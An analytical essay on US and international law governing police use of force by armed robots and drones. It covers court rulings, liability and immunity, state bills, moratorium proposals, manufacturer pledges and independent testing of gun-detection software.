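A court can overrule a police superintendent, but usually only after the police have hurt someone who then sues. In the United States, most of these lawsuits rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Shooting someone counts as a seizure, so the force has to be reasonable. The Supreme Court's main rulings on police use of force involved officers who were at the scene, and none involved a robot.

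### The constitutional test

The rule on deadly force comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). In October 1974, Edward Garner, a teenager, took a purse and ten dollars from a house in Memphis. Elton Hymon, a police officer answering a report of the burglary, found him crouching by a fence behind the house. Hymon shone a torch on Garner's face and hands, saw no weapon and was "reasonably sure" that he was unarmed. When Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head.

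Tennessee law let police use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the law was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed deadly force against unarmed suspects who were not dangerous. Police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They must also give a warning where feasible.

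The Court has refused to put a percentage on probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it let police arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine, although the drugs may have belonged to only one of them. Judges might expect stronger evidence before a killing than before an arrest, but no court has specified how much stronger. A department that wants a force threshold of 90% or 98% will have to set it in its own policy.

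*Graham v. Connor* (1989), which FindLaw reproduces, applied the reasonableness test to all police force during a stop or arrest, deadly or not. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer thought this suspicious, though nothing had happened at the shop, and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers arrived, and one mistook the effects of his low blood sugar for drunkenness. They handcuffed him and threw him headfirst into a police car, and he suffered a broken foot during the encounter.

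The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the police had acted lawfully. It told the lower court to ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without considering the officers' motives or using hindsight. The most important factors, as quoted in Police Magazine, are how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

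Under this test, force based on a reasonable mistake is lawful. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone has not violated the Fourth Amendment if a reasonable officer would have believed the phone was a gun and the man was about to fire. Judges must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often make in tense and fast-changing situations. A remote operator who has watched a quiet room for ten minutes has a much weaker claim to that allowance.

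In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that judges assessing a police shooting must consider everything relevant that came before the shot, whichever side it helps. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled for him. The Supreme Court rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule.

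The Court did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. The question could matter if police drove a robot into a frightened man's bedroom and then treated his reaction as a threat.

### A man alone in a room

Suppose a man threatens his neighbour with a gun and goes back to his flat. Police evacuate the building, surround it and send in a robot with a firearm. The operator, in a van two streets away, sees the man, alone in his kitchen, raise something dark towards the robot.

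If an officer were standing in the doorway instead of the robot, he could probably shoot lawfully, even if the object turned out to be a phone. The robot's operator probably could not, because although the alleged crime is serious, the man can't immediately hurt anybody and can't easily escape from a surrounded building. In *Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that failing to catch a suspect who threatens nobody doesn't justify killing him. Hot Air's *The advent of police killer robots* (2016) similarly doubted that existing rules would justify sending a robot to kill a gunman who has stopped firing while every officer is behind cover. It warned that commanders might do so because the risk to officers was low.

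The police could argue that the man might shoot at officers through a window. The argument would be weak if all the officers were behind cover, but strong if the man walked to the window and aimed at somebody in the street. The operator would be equally safe in both cases, so his safety can't determine whether the shot is lawful.

Having time to wait weakens the operator's defence but doesn't remove it. Several federal appeals courts have held that police need not try every alternative before using force that is otherwise justified. In *Plakas v. Drinski* (1994), a man charged at an officer with a fireplace poker, and the court rejected the argument that police should have tried a chemical spray or a dog. But that officer was about to be hit. In the kitchen, the force isn't justified in the first place, partly because the operator could wait.

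No Supreme Court judgment settles the newer question of whether an operator has a duty to replay recorded video. FLETC's *Part II*, training material from the federal police academies, explains that judges consider only the facts an officer reasonably knew at the time. If investigators later sharpen the footage and find a phone, they can't use that against the operator. But if he could have replayed the clip in five seconds and seen the phone himself, he may have been unreasonable not to look. Since *Barnes*, a judge would at least have to consider the earlier footage, including any that shows the man making a call with the dark object.

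If there is a hostage in the kitchen, the man may be about to kill someone, so the operator can lawfully fire on less certain evidence about the object than if everyone were safe. Someone may die if the operator waits, and shouting a warning may provoke the killing. The operator still needs good reason to believe that he has identified the right person and that the man is about to attack. The ACLU notes that a weapon can be unconstitutional if it is so unreliable that it is likely to hurt bystanders.

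If police shoot a hostage, she may have less legal protection than her captor. The Fourth Amendment covers people whom police seize intentionally, and in *Landol-Rivera v. Cruz Cosme* (1990), a federal appeals court held that officers who accidentally shot a hostage had not seized him. A hostage hit by a shot aimed at someone else must usually prove that the police conduct "shocks the conscience", which is much harder than proving that it was unreasonable. But if a robot's operator mistakes the hostage for the gunman and aims at her, he has seized her, and she would only have to prove that the shot was unreasonable.

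The law is also looser if the robot carries pepper spray. *Garner*'s limits apply to deadly force, but a judge would weigh the spray under *Graham*'s general test. Police might lawfully use the robot to spray a man who has threatened his neighbour and refuses to come out, even though nobody is in immediate danger. Rules for less-lethal robots will therefore have to come mostly from legislatures and police departments.

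### The human-rights standard

The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials are stricter than the US test. A UN congress on crime adopted them in Havana in 1990. They let police use firearms against people only in response to grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They allow intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

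This standard forbids shooting the man alone in his kitchen, because the police can protect everyone by staying outside. It could permit the shot that saves the hostage, but only if negotiation or lesser force would not be enough. US judges ask whether the officer's choice fell within a reasonable range, whereas the Basic Principles require that he had no other way to save a life. The difference matters more with an explosive charge like the one in Dallas, because police who detonate one beside a man usually intend to kill him and so would have to meet the strictest part of the Basic Principles.

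Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, called the central idea the "protect life" principle, under which police may intentionally take a life only to save another. *Garner* permits somewhat more. Police may in some cases kill a fleeing suspect because he has already committed a violent crime, without proof that he is about to attack anyone.

Human-rights courts also allow for honest mistakes, but they look harder at the people who supplied the information. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers believed that the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control, but none of them was armed or had a detonator, and the car held no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had good reason for their belief.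 It still ruled against Britain, by ten votes to nine, because the officials who planned the operation had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong, and had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties.

Police make the same mistake when they pass on a doubtful gun detection as "man with a gun." Under *McCann*, a state could be responsible for that failure even if the person who fired was blameless. A US judge can also consider bad planning, but a lawsuit against the officer still depends mainly on what the officer reasonably believed.

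The Basic Principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a Texas police department for breaking them. Amnesty International reported in 2015 that no US state's law on lethal force met international standards. Some states have since tightened their laws. California's law, in force since 2020, allows deadly force only when necessary to defend human life. It calls a threat imminent only if the person appears to have the "present ability, opportunity, and apparent intent" to cause death or serious injury immediately. A man alone in a surrounded flat may have the ability and intent to do this, but he has little opportunity.

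### The same rules or stricter ones

The simplest approach to robots is to apply the rules that already bind officers. After Dallas, the ACLU said it generally makes no legal difference whether police kill with a robot, a gun or a fist. Judges must always ask whether the threat was imminent and whether lethal force was a reasonable last resort. The ACLU still wanted policymakers to limit remote force to extraordinary situations, partly because an operator perceives less than someone at the scene.

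Isaacs and colleagues use the term "regulatory parity" for extending existing rules to robots. A legislature could achieve much of this with a short law, for example by requiring a warrant for a robot to search a home whenever an officer would need one. Parity works well for rules that restrain police, because an unjustified search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out.

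Parity works less well for rules that give police extra powers because their job is dangerous. An officer who stops a suspect may pat down the suspect's clothes for weapons if there is reason to think the suspect is armed. This power exists to protect the officer, so there is little reason to extend it to a machine. For the same reason, Isaacs and colleagues conclude that the standards for robotic force should be "far more stringent" than those for officers. They suggest strong duties to de-escalate, and perhaps a rule that robots may use less-lethal force only where police would otherwise have used lethal force.

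Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, who wrote *Policing Police Robots*, doubts that the old test is clear when applied to robots. In Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, she points out that the law assumes humans are making decisions about immediate threats to humans, and asks what "objectively reasonable" robotic force would look like. She has mostly framed the problem rather than proposed a threshold. She worries that police will acquire the robots before anyone has answered the question.

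*Garner* offers some support for a stricter rule. Tennessee had defended its law by citing the centuries-old right to kill a fleeing felon. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this right dated from a time when deadly force almost always meant a hand-to-hand struggle, in which the officer risked his own life. Once police carried handguns, they could kill from a distance, and the old rule had much harsher consequences. A robot increases the distance again. But the Court tightened the rule for all deadly force rather than writing a special rule for handguns.

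A police sniper 100 metres away and behind cover may be in no more danger than a robot's operator. If the law allowed the sniper to shoot the man in the kitchen but barred the operator from using a robot to do so, a commander could avoid the restriction by using the sniper. A stricter rule should therefore apply whenever nobody is in immediate danger, whatever the weapon. Extra rules for robots are still justified where the machine creates an extra problem, such as a narrow camera view or a delayed link.

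Operators need a written rule because the reasonableness test gives them very little guidance beforehand on, for example, how long to watch an unclear object. Opponents can argue that the test already takes account of distance and time, and that may well be true when a careful judge applies it two years later. A written rule could also influence the courts. In *Garner*, the Court noted that only 7.5% of police and city policies explicitly allowed deadly force against any felon, and took this as evidence that police did not need the power. If most departments banned remote force against people who threaten nobody, judges might eventually treat such force as unreasonable.

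### Whether a machine may decide

The argument for a stricter rule on remote force depends on the operator being safe. The separate claim that a machine must never decide to use force would apply even if an officer beside the machine were in danger.

Heyns gave the best-known version of this claim in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which called for national moratoria on lethal robots that choose their own targets. He doubted that such machines could make the judgements the law requires, and he also thought that a person's death should follow from a human decision. Software can't understand what it means to kill, and the person it targets can't appeal to its conscience.

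Peter Asaro argues that software might learn to recognise raised hands, but whether a threat is immediate also depends on what the person intends and could do next. The legal guidelines were written for people who can interpret both. In 2016 he urged researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against humans.

Isaacs and colleagues call autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter", mainly because they can malfunction and it is difficult to hold anyone responsible. These are practical objections, so better machines and liability law would weaken them. Heyns's objection would still apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do.

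The hardest case for Heyns is a gunman shooting pupils one after another when the robot has lost its link to the operator. A machine that fired only at a person who was visibly shooting might save several children. Their parents would have good reason to care more about that than about whether a human had approved the shot, and the state has a duty to protect the children's lives too. But this example assumes that the machine can tell the gunman from an armed guard who is firing at him, and the existing evidence on gun detection comes nowhere near supporting that. A ban is therefore easy to defend today on practical grounds alone, but the case for a permanent ban depends on accepting Heyns's view of dignity.

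American courts have already dealt with weapons that fire without a human decision. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty Iowa farmhouse had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door, and it wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles. The state's supreme court upheld his $30,000 award because the owners could not use a device to inflict harm that they could not lawfully have inflicted in person.

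The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, is stricter about devices set to shoot intruders than about people who shoot intruders themselves. It protects the person who set the device only if the intruder was in fact someone he could lawfully have shot, and a reasonable mistake is no excuse. If legislatures applied this rule to police, a department that let software decide whether to shoot would bear the risk of every sensing error, even one that any officer might have made.

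### Who is liable for a sensing error

Suppose software labels a clarinet as a rifle, the operator accepts the label, a supervisor approves the shot and the robot wounds a student. The student could sue the operator, the supervisor, the city that employs them or the company that made the system.

| Defendant | What she would usually have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | No reasonable operator would have used this force | Relying on the software may have been reasonable |
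| Supervisor | His own conduct, such as approving the shot, was unconstitutional | He may have relied on the operator's account |
| City | Its policy, custom or top policymaker caused the violation | One employee's mistake is not enough |
| Manufacturer | The product was defective, or its warnings were inadequate | It will argue that humans made the final decision |

Each defendant can blame somebody else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine he barely controls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The student might also lose against every defendant, because none of them behaved badly enough to be liable. Under *Graham*, a court would judge the officers who pointed guns at Taki Allen by the report they had received, because the cancellation never reached them.

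A senior officer's approval can make it easier to sue the city. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a single decision by an official with final authority can count as city policy. If state or local law had given final authority to the senior officers named in San Francisco's abandoned clause, the city could have been liable for a wrongful killing they approved, even without an earlier pattern of abuse.

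A city can also be liable for failing to train its staff if it was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. A log of false alarms would help a victim prove that the city knew of the risk. A cautious city lawyer might therefore prefer that the city not keep one, which is a good reason for legislatures to require these logs.

In assessing manufacturers' liability, Isaacs and colleagues distinguish misuse from malfunction. If an officer maliciously orders a robot to hurt someone, the officer should be liable, though the company may share the blame if it foresaw such misuse and didn't include a lock-out. If a robot on a proper patrol runs into a bystander, they suggest presuming that the manufacturer is at fault. The clarinet case doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the software made the error but two people accepted it. Isaacs and colleagues would not let police escape liability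 by delegating more to the machine, and they suggest that operators should perhaps face more liability as autonomy increases, to discourage departments from automating judgements about people.

### How qualified immunity weakens deterrence

Even if the operator acted unreasonably, he may not have to pay damages. Qualified immunity protects officials from federal claims for damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, a court must often have already ruled the conduct unlawful in a case with very similar facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier judgment had forbidden releasing a dog on someone who was lying down, but the court decided that this had not clearly established the rights of a man who was sitting.

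For years to come, each new sensor, payload or level of autonomy in police robots will give defendants another way to distinguish earlier cases. Since 2009, judges have also been free to grant qualified immunity without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. When they do, the right is still not clearly established, so the next victim may face the same obstacle.

The courts created this immunity to protect officials who make reasonable mistakes in difficult jobs. An operator in a safe van needs less of that protection, but removing it altogether could make operators so afraid of lawsuits that commanders would send armed officers into the flat instead.

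Immunity is only part of the reason lawsuits deter officers so little. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied payments in 44 large US jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011 and found that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money victims received, while their employers paid almost all the rest. Most deterrence therefore has to work through cities, which can't claim qualified immunity but are liable only for their own policies, customs and failures. Hymon, the officer who shot Edward Garner, was immune because he had relied on Tennessee's law in good faith, but the courts still had to decide whether the city was liable.

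The Policing Project suggests that a task force consider removing immunity when someone recklessly or negligently causes an injury with an armed robot. Colorado has gone further for police in general, and since 2020 has let people sue officers under the state constitution without qualified immunity as a defence. An officer who did not act in good faith may have to pay up to $25,000 personally.

Isaacs and colleagues also propose a compensation fund, modelled on the one that pays Americans injured by vaccines. Manufacturers and police departments would finance it through a levy on each product, and victims would claim against the fund, so qualified immunity would not apply. Regulators would set a lower levy for robots with better safeguards and fewer past claims. If wrongful injuries cost the fund $2 million each, and one model causes one in every 10,000 deployments, its levy would have to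 be about $200 per deployment. The levy for a model that caused half as many would be about $100. The student with the clarinet would be compensated without having to prove who was at fault. But a department could treat the levy as a running cost, so a separate investigation into why the operator fired would still be needed.

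## Who should set the thresholds

Someone has to decide in advance how certain an operator must be to use force, since lawsuits and compensation funds matter only after police have hurt somebody. The Supreme Court has declined to put a number on probable cause, and the departmental policies in San Francisco, New York and New Orleans contain no number either.

Using a force threshold of, say, 90% involves three tasks: weighing the harm of hurting an innocent person against the harm of missing an attacker, measuring how often the software and its operator are wrong, and judging whether a particular suspect meets the threshold. A city council can weigh the harms but can't test a gun detector, and the engineers who can test it have no special right to decide how many mistakes a city should accept.

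Drink-driving law already splits the work in this way. State legislatures set the limit, which is 0.08% alcohol in the blood in most of the United States and 0.05% in Utah, where lawmakers weighed the harms differently. A federal agency publishes a list of breath-testing devices that meet its specifications. A police officer then tests a particular driver, who can challenge the result in court. Nobody would let the device's manufacturer set the legal limit. The comparison is imperfect because no machine can measure an intention to shoot as it can measure alcohol, so a robot's errors are much harder to measure.

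### Weighing the harms

If waiting is impossible, anyone who sets a threshold has in effect decided how much worse wrongful force is than a missed threat. A threshold of 98% treats it as 49 times as bad. An engineer who leaves software that recommends force at a default threshold of 50% has treated the two as equally bad, and so has made a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

A department should publish its reasons for choosing a threshold, because the number alone doesn't show them. It might choose 98% because it thinks wrongful force is terrible, or because its operators can nearly always wait safely. The second reason would be weaker if someone were being held hostage, but the first would not.

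Elected representatives have the best claim to weigh the harms, because voters can remove them. Police know far more about standoffs, so legislators should listen to them about what is practical, but the rule exists to restrain the police. In San Francisco, officers also have a second chance to influence the rules. After an October 2026 public hearing on the drone policy, the police commission sent the policy to labour negotiations, according to World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨*, a Chinese-language article based on reporting by the news site CalMatters.

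A majority can still choose thresholds that are bad for a minority. If police use armed robots mostly in a few neighbourhoods, voters elsewhere get some of the protection and almost none of the risk. The Policing Project therefore wants a task force to study public opinion, especially in the communities where police would be most likely to use the robots.

Survey answers will depend heavily on the questions. People who read about a robot rescuing a hostage will probably be more favourable than those who read about one shooting a teenager with a bag of crisps. A useful survey would describe both and ask how many mistakes of one kind people would accept to prevent one of the other. Politicians' votes are a poor substitute for such a survey. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote on lethal robots within a week, and the city's residents probably did not change their minds that quickly.

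### What California's councils must approve

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get approval from their local governing body before using certain military equipment, including drones and ground robots. A city council has to vote in public on a written policy, and it may approve the equipment only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians equally safe. The police must then report every year on how they used the equipment, any complaints and any breaches of the policy, and the council votes on whether to renew its approval.

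AB 481 specifies who must approve a robot but leaves the content of the policy to the council. It doesn't ban weapons or require any level of accuracy, so San Francisco could approve lethal force and then forbid it under the same law. A council could use the yearly vote to demand a count of false alarms, but the law doesn't require one.

The process also depends on police bringing their plans to the council. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the city's police have expanded their drone use beyond their written policy in the two years since they began regular flights, and have "evaded existing local and state oversight". EFF campaigns against much police surveillance, so this is a critic's reading. If they are right, a legal duty to seek approval was not enough to make police seek it, even in a city where armed robots had made national news.

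Councils can also exert control, though less precisely, by approving or rejecting contracts. World Journal reports that Minneapolis's council rejected a contract for Skydio police drones after residents protested, while Santa Ana, California, approved one worth $682,900. A rich donor can weaken this control. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, gave San Francisco's police $9.4 million in 2025 to expand their drones and other surveillance. AB 481 partly addresses this by also requiring police to get approval before they accept donations of the equipment it covers.

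Police departments often help one another in a siege, and a city's rule may not bind officers from outside. A county sheriff may bring a robot that the city would never have bought. A statewide minimum would prevent a commander from getting around a city's ban by calling in a neighbouring department, and cities could still set stricter rules.

### State laws and bills

Few states have set such a minimum. Isaacs told Governing (*The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*) that fewer than half of states had policies on police drones, and most of those concern surveillance more than force.

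North Dakota passed an early law on police drones in 2015. The original bill banned all weapons on them, but after a police association objected, lawmakers limited the ban to lethal weapons, which left departments free to use Tasers or pepper spray. Virginia barred its police from deploying weaponised drones of any kind. Both laws cover only aircraft, so a department in either state could copy the Dallas plan with a ground robot without breaking either one.

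In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill to ban armed robots. AB 2681, introduced by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, would have made it an offence to build, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot fitted with a weapon, with a fine of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681*. Its exemptions included defence contractors, academic research and film props that fire blanks, but it had no general exception for police. Audacy's *Gov Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill* reports that it passed both chambers without a "no" vote, and that police groups objected at the last minute. Weber felt "blindsided" and planned to try again, according to DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024).

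Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2681 on 22 September 2024. His *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) supported the bill's aim but objected that police sometimes use robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed and barricaded suspects, to drive them into the open or to protect officers. ACLU California Action (2024) called the robots "remote-controlled killing machines" that were unnecessary and dangerous, but this doesn't address Newsom's defense of less-lethal force.

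Newsom's example is realistic, since police in Lubbock had used a robot to fire tear gas into a gunman's hotel room. But it supports only an exception for irritants in sieges. A California governor can't amend an ordinary bill, so by vetoing this one to keep tear gas available, Newsom also left each city and county free to decide about guns and explosives.

Massachusetts has come closest to a state law covering both ground robots and drones. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that state lawmakers have filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The latest, the Responsible Robotics Act (H.5444), passed the state House by 155 votes to 1, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. It would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, and the use of any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain a person. People harmed by a violation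 could sue.

A version of the bill published by the Massachusetts Legislature counts irritants and kinetic projectiles as weapons. It applies to people acting "under color of law" (with official authority), and a knowing violation could bring up to five years in prison. That would deter a department far more than California's $2,000 fine, which is trivial compared with the price of a police robot.

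However, Mondaq describes exceptions that let police use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving imminent threats. If the emergency exception extends to armed robots, it could undo much of the ban. Police in Dallas would certainly have claimed that Micah Johnson was an imminent threat, and the commander who wanted to use the robot would decide whether the exception applied. The warrant and periodic reporting requirements wouldn't settle that question.

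In June 2026, H.5444 was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. The bill probably didn't become law. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans were realising no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. He overlooked Virginia's ban, but he is unlikely to have written this if Massachusetts had just passed such a law.

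New York has a bill with the same name, S3133. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that it carries penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 and exempts some law enforcement. Officials could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when they perceive an imminent threat to life. That would allow a charge that blows off a door, but apparently not one set off beside a person. The distinction is sensible in principle but may be hard to apply, since the police in Dixmont thought they were only knocking down a wall.

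| Law or bill | Machines covered | What police could still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | Drones | Use less-lethal weapons | Enacted |
| California AB 2681 | Ground robots and drones | Use unarmed robots | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Ground robots and drones | Dispose of bombs and respond to imminent threats | Passed the House; in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
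| New York S3133 | Ground robots and drones | Dispose of explosives and destroy property to save lives | Still a proposal in mid-2026 |
| New York City bill, 2026 | Ground robots | Use drones, which it leaves out | Proposed |

A bill from New York City Council member Jennifer Gutierrez would forbid police to use or threaten to use an armed robot, or to use any robot in a way likely to injure someone, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The department's policy already keeps weapons off its robots, but the police can change that policy without the council's approval, which they couldn't do with a law. The bill leaves out drones, a serious gap because departments are buying them faster than any other kind of robot.

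Drafters also have to decide how likely an injury must be before the law forbids a use. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model an earlier New York City bill that covered armed robots and uses "substantially likely" to do grave harm. A state bill described by the Tenth Amendment Center (2022) would have banned even unarmed robots that could cause injury. Any drone can fall on somebody and any bomb-disposal robot can run over a foot, so police could hardly use robots at all under that wording.

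Popular Science mentions two broader state bills. One in Montana would stop anyone, including police, from arming robots, and one in Rhode Island would stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even without weapons. Neither had passed in 2025. The federal bills would instead support a trial of less-lethal police drones, so Congress may end up funding experiments with police robots while states restrict them.

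### A moratorium or a ban

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robotic force, lethal and less-lethal. Its draft rules would forbid police from arming a robot for use against people, using any robot in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or physically threatening anyone with a robot. It argues that the risk is unreasonable for now because police have too little oversight and too much protection from liability, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots would affect people and their rights.

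Isaacs told Governing that arming robots might sometimes be appropriate, "but at least now, the evidence isn't there". Better evidence and oversight could therefore end the moratorium, but they would not satisfy someone who shares Heyns's objection to machines that decide to kill.

One way to end it would be through a task force, which the Policing Project gives six jobs:

- review the armed robots and drones on the market or in development, in the United States and abroad
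- write criteria for judging them, covering matters such as accuracy, transparency and data security
- study public opinion
- identify the safeguards and use-of-force standards that police would need first
- consider long-term safety and existential risk
- propose changes to the law, including on immunity

A body that includes community advocates and civil-society groups could do useful work on the thresholds, but it would be both writing the test and advising on how much error to accept. A legislature should hear that advice and then vote on the acceptable error, because otherwise the choice could go unnoticed in a technical appendix.

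The proposal also sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone to lift the moratorium. Supporters of less-lethal robots could reasonably fear that a temporary ban would become permanent because nobody ended it. A fixed date for the task force's report, followed by a compulsory vote, would address this fear. Research could continue during the ban, since departments can test operators with unarmed drones and dummy triggers.

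A separate rule in the framework would stop robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except in search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. It isn't clear how this would apply to the robot in Los Angeles County that took a suspect's gun with its claw, or to the drone in Sacramento that used a magnet. Drafters should state whether police may disarm people this way.

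EFF wants an indefinite ban. It argues that San Francisco's rule is too narrow because that rule prohibits only deadly force, and only by ground robots. It also wants cities and states to stop buying weaponised machines. A purchasing ban is easier to enforce than a ban on use, since auditors can check invoices but may never learn that an officer used a robot to threaten someone. It wouldn't stop officers from attaching an explosive to a robot the department already owns, so a city would need both bans.

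EFF includes tear gas and other less-lethal weapons partly because of "mission creep", its term for police acquiring a technology for one purpose and then using it for more and more others. Police have used handheld Tasers on people in handcuffs, which gives some support to this worry.

### Whether a ban would remove an alternative to guns

People who favour less-lethal robots reply that a ban could lead to deaths. If police can't send a robot with pepper spray into an armed man's flat, they may send officers with rifles, who will shoot if he raises his gun. The four members of Axon's ethics board who voted for a trial of Project ION found a version of this argument persuasive.

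Whether a robot armed with pepper spray reduces total harm depends on how often police use it instead of a gun and how often they use it instead of patient negotiation. Suppose a police shooting causes a harm of 10 and the robot's pepper spray a harm of 2. Each spraying that prevents a shooting reduces harm by 8, while each spraying of someone police would otherwise have talked out adds 2. The robot reduces total harm only if there are fewer than four of these extra sprayings for every shooting it prevents.

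The figure of four comes from weighing the harms, so legislators should set it, and some would set it much higher. Researchers can count the actual number of extra sprayings. Chicago's handheld Tasers didn't reduce shootings, so they would fail the test whatever the harms were. The ratio for a robot would depend on a department's training as well as the weapon.

Opponents can also point out that guns are rarely the only alternative. Police can wait, keep talking through a robot's loudspeaker, or fire gas through a window from a launcher on the ground. This reply works well when a man is alone in a surrounded building, but it is weaker if he has a hostage in an upper-floor room the launcher can't reach.

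Better information might make the weapon unnecessary, though the evidence for that is also thin. According to World Journal, a February 2026 study by a criminal-law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found that drones shorten police response times, but found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or other uses of force. Police shootings are rare in any one city, so a modest fall would be hard to detect. Still, the finding is a reason not to generalise from the cases involving lighters in Chula Vista and Everett.

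Isaacs and colleagues suggested, as a compromise, letting police use less-lethal robots only where they would otherwise have used lethal force. If officers obeyed this rule exactly, the robots would cause no extra sprayings. In practice, officers might read it as allowing robots whenever the law would let them shoot. They hold their fire in many such cases, so they would still use some extra force.

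The Policing Project also argues that police who dislike regulation have a selfish reason to want limits on the robots they value. If a department arms a robot without rules and the robot injures somebody, the public may turn against unarmed robots as well, including those that search for missing people.

### What the manufacturers promise

Where legislatures have not acted, manufacturers make many of these decisions by choosing what to sell. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

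The promise doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it. Ghost Robotics had already built a robot that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military, according to the ACLU of Florida. A police department that wants an armed robot dog can buy from Ghost Robotics instead.

Boston Dynamics backs its promise with terms of sale that, a spokesperson told Popular Science, "prohibit any attempted weaponization of the robot". The company could refuse further support to a customer that broke them, which would hurt a department that relies on software updates. But that penalty would come only after the robot had been weaponized, and the terms would be unlikely to stop officers improvising in the middle of a siege, as they did in Dallas.

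Boston Dynamics representatives also testified for the Massachusetts bill in July 2025, together with the main trade association for drones and robots. A law would bind the company's competitors and protect its sales from the damage that a killing by any robot dog might do. Legislators should therefore check whether the exceptions suit the company better than the public, though its interest doesn't make the law a bad idea.

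Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, by contrast, retreated from the company's promise in June 2026. He told a podcast interviewer that it was "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them. EFF concluded that Skydio won't restrict what its customers do with their drones, but that conclusion is broader than Bry's answer, which was about the military.

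Bry has a point about authority, because nobody elected him. But leaving the choice to the customer gives it to the police department, which the rule is supposed to restrain. His change of mind is also a good argument for legislation, because cities that relied on Skydio's earlier promise had no vote on whether the company kept it.

### Who should measure the errors

Manufacturers know the most about how their systems fail, but they also have the most to gain from overstating how well they work. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv's customers included a school in Utica, New York, where a student had carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Evolv settled the case. A police department that relied on the company's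 claims could not easily have discovered the problem beforehand.

Police already buy equipment that outsiders have tested. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, writes the standard for body armour, approved laboratories test vests by shooting at them, and the institute lists the models that pass. Gun detectors would need a test more like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on pictures they haven't seen and publishes the error rates. In 2019 it reported that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A similar test of gun detectors could answer part of the question that Taki Allen's family raised.

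The test pictures would have to resemble what police see on the job, including night scenes, replica weapons, phones, tools and people who are lawfully armed. The tester should keep the pictures secret so that companies can't train their software on them, and it should not depend on those companies for income. It should also test operators together with the software, since a good detector with a hurried operator may do worse than a mediocre one with a careful operator.

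Laboratory results still need checking against real calls, and no single department has enough real calls to do this alone. A department that used robotic force once a year would need 150 years to collect the 150 or so error-free cases that would justify a 98% threshold. A hundred such departments reporting to one body would need 18 months. One reckless department among 99 careful ones could go unnoticed in the combined figure, so the body should also publish each department's count.

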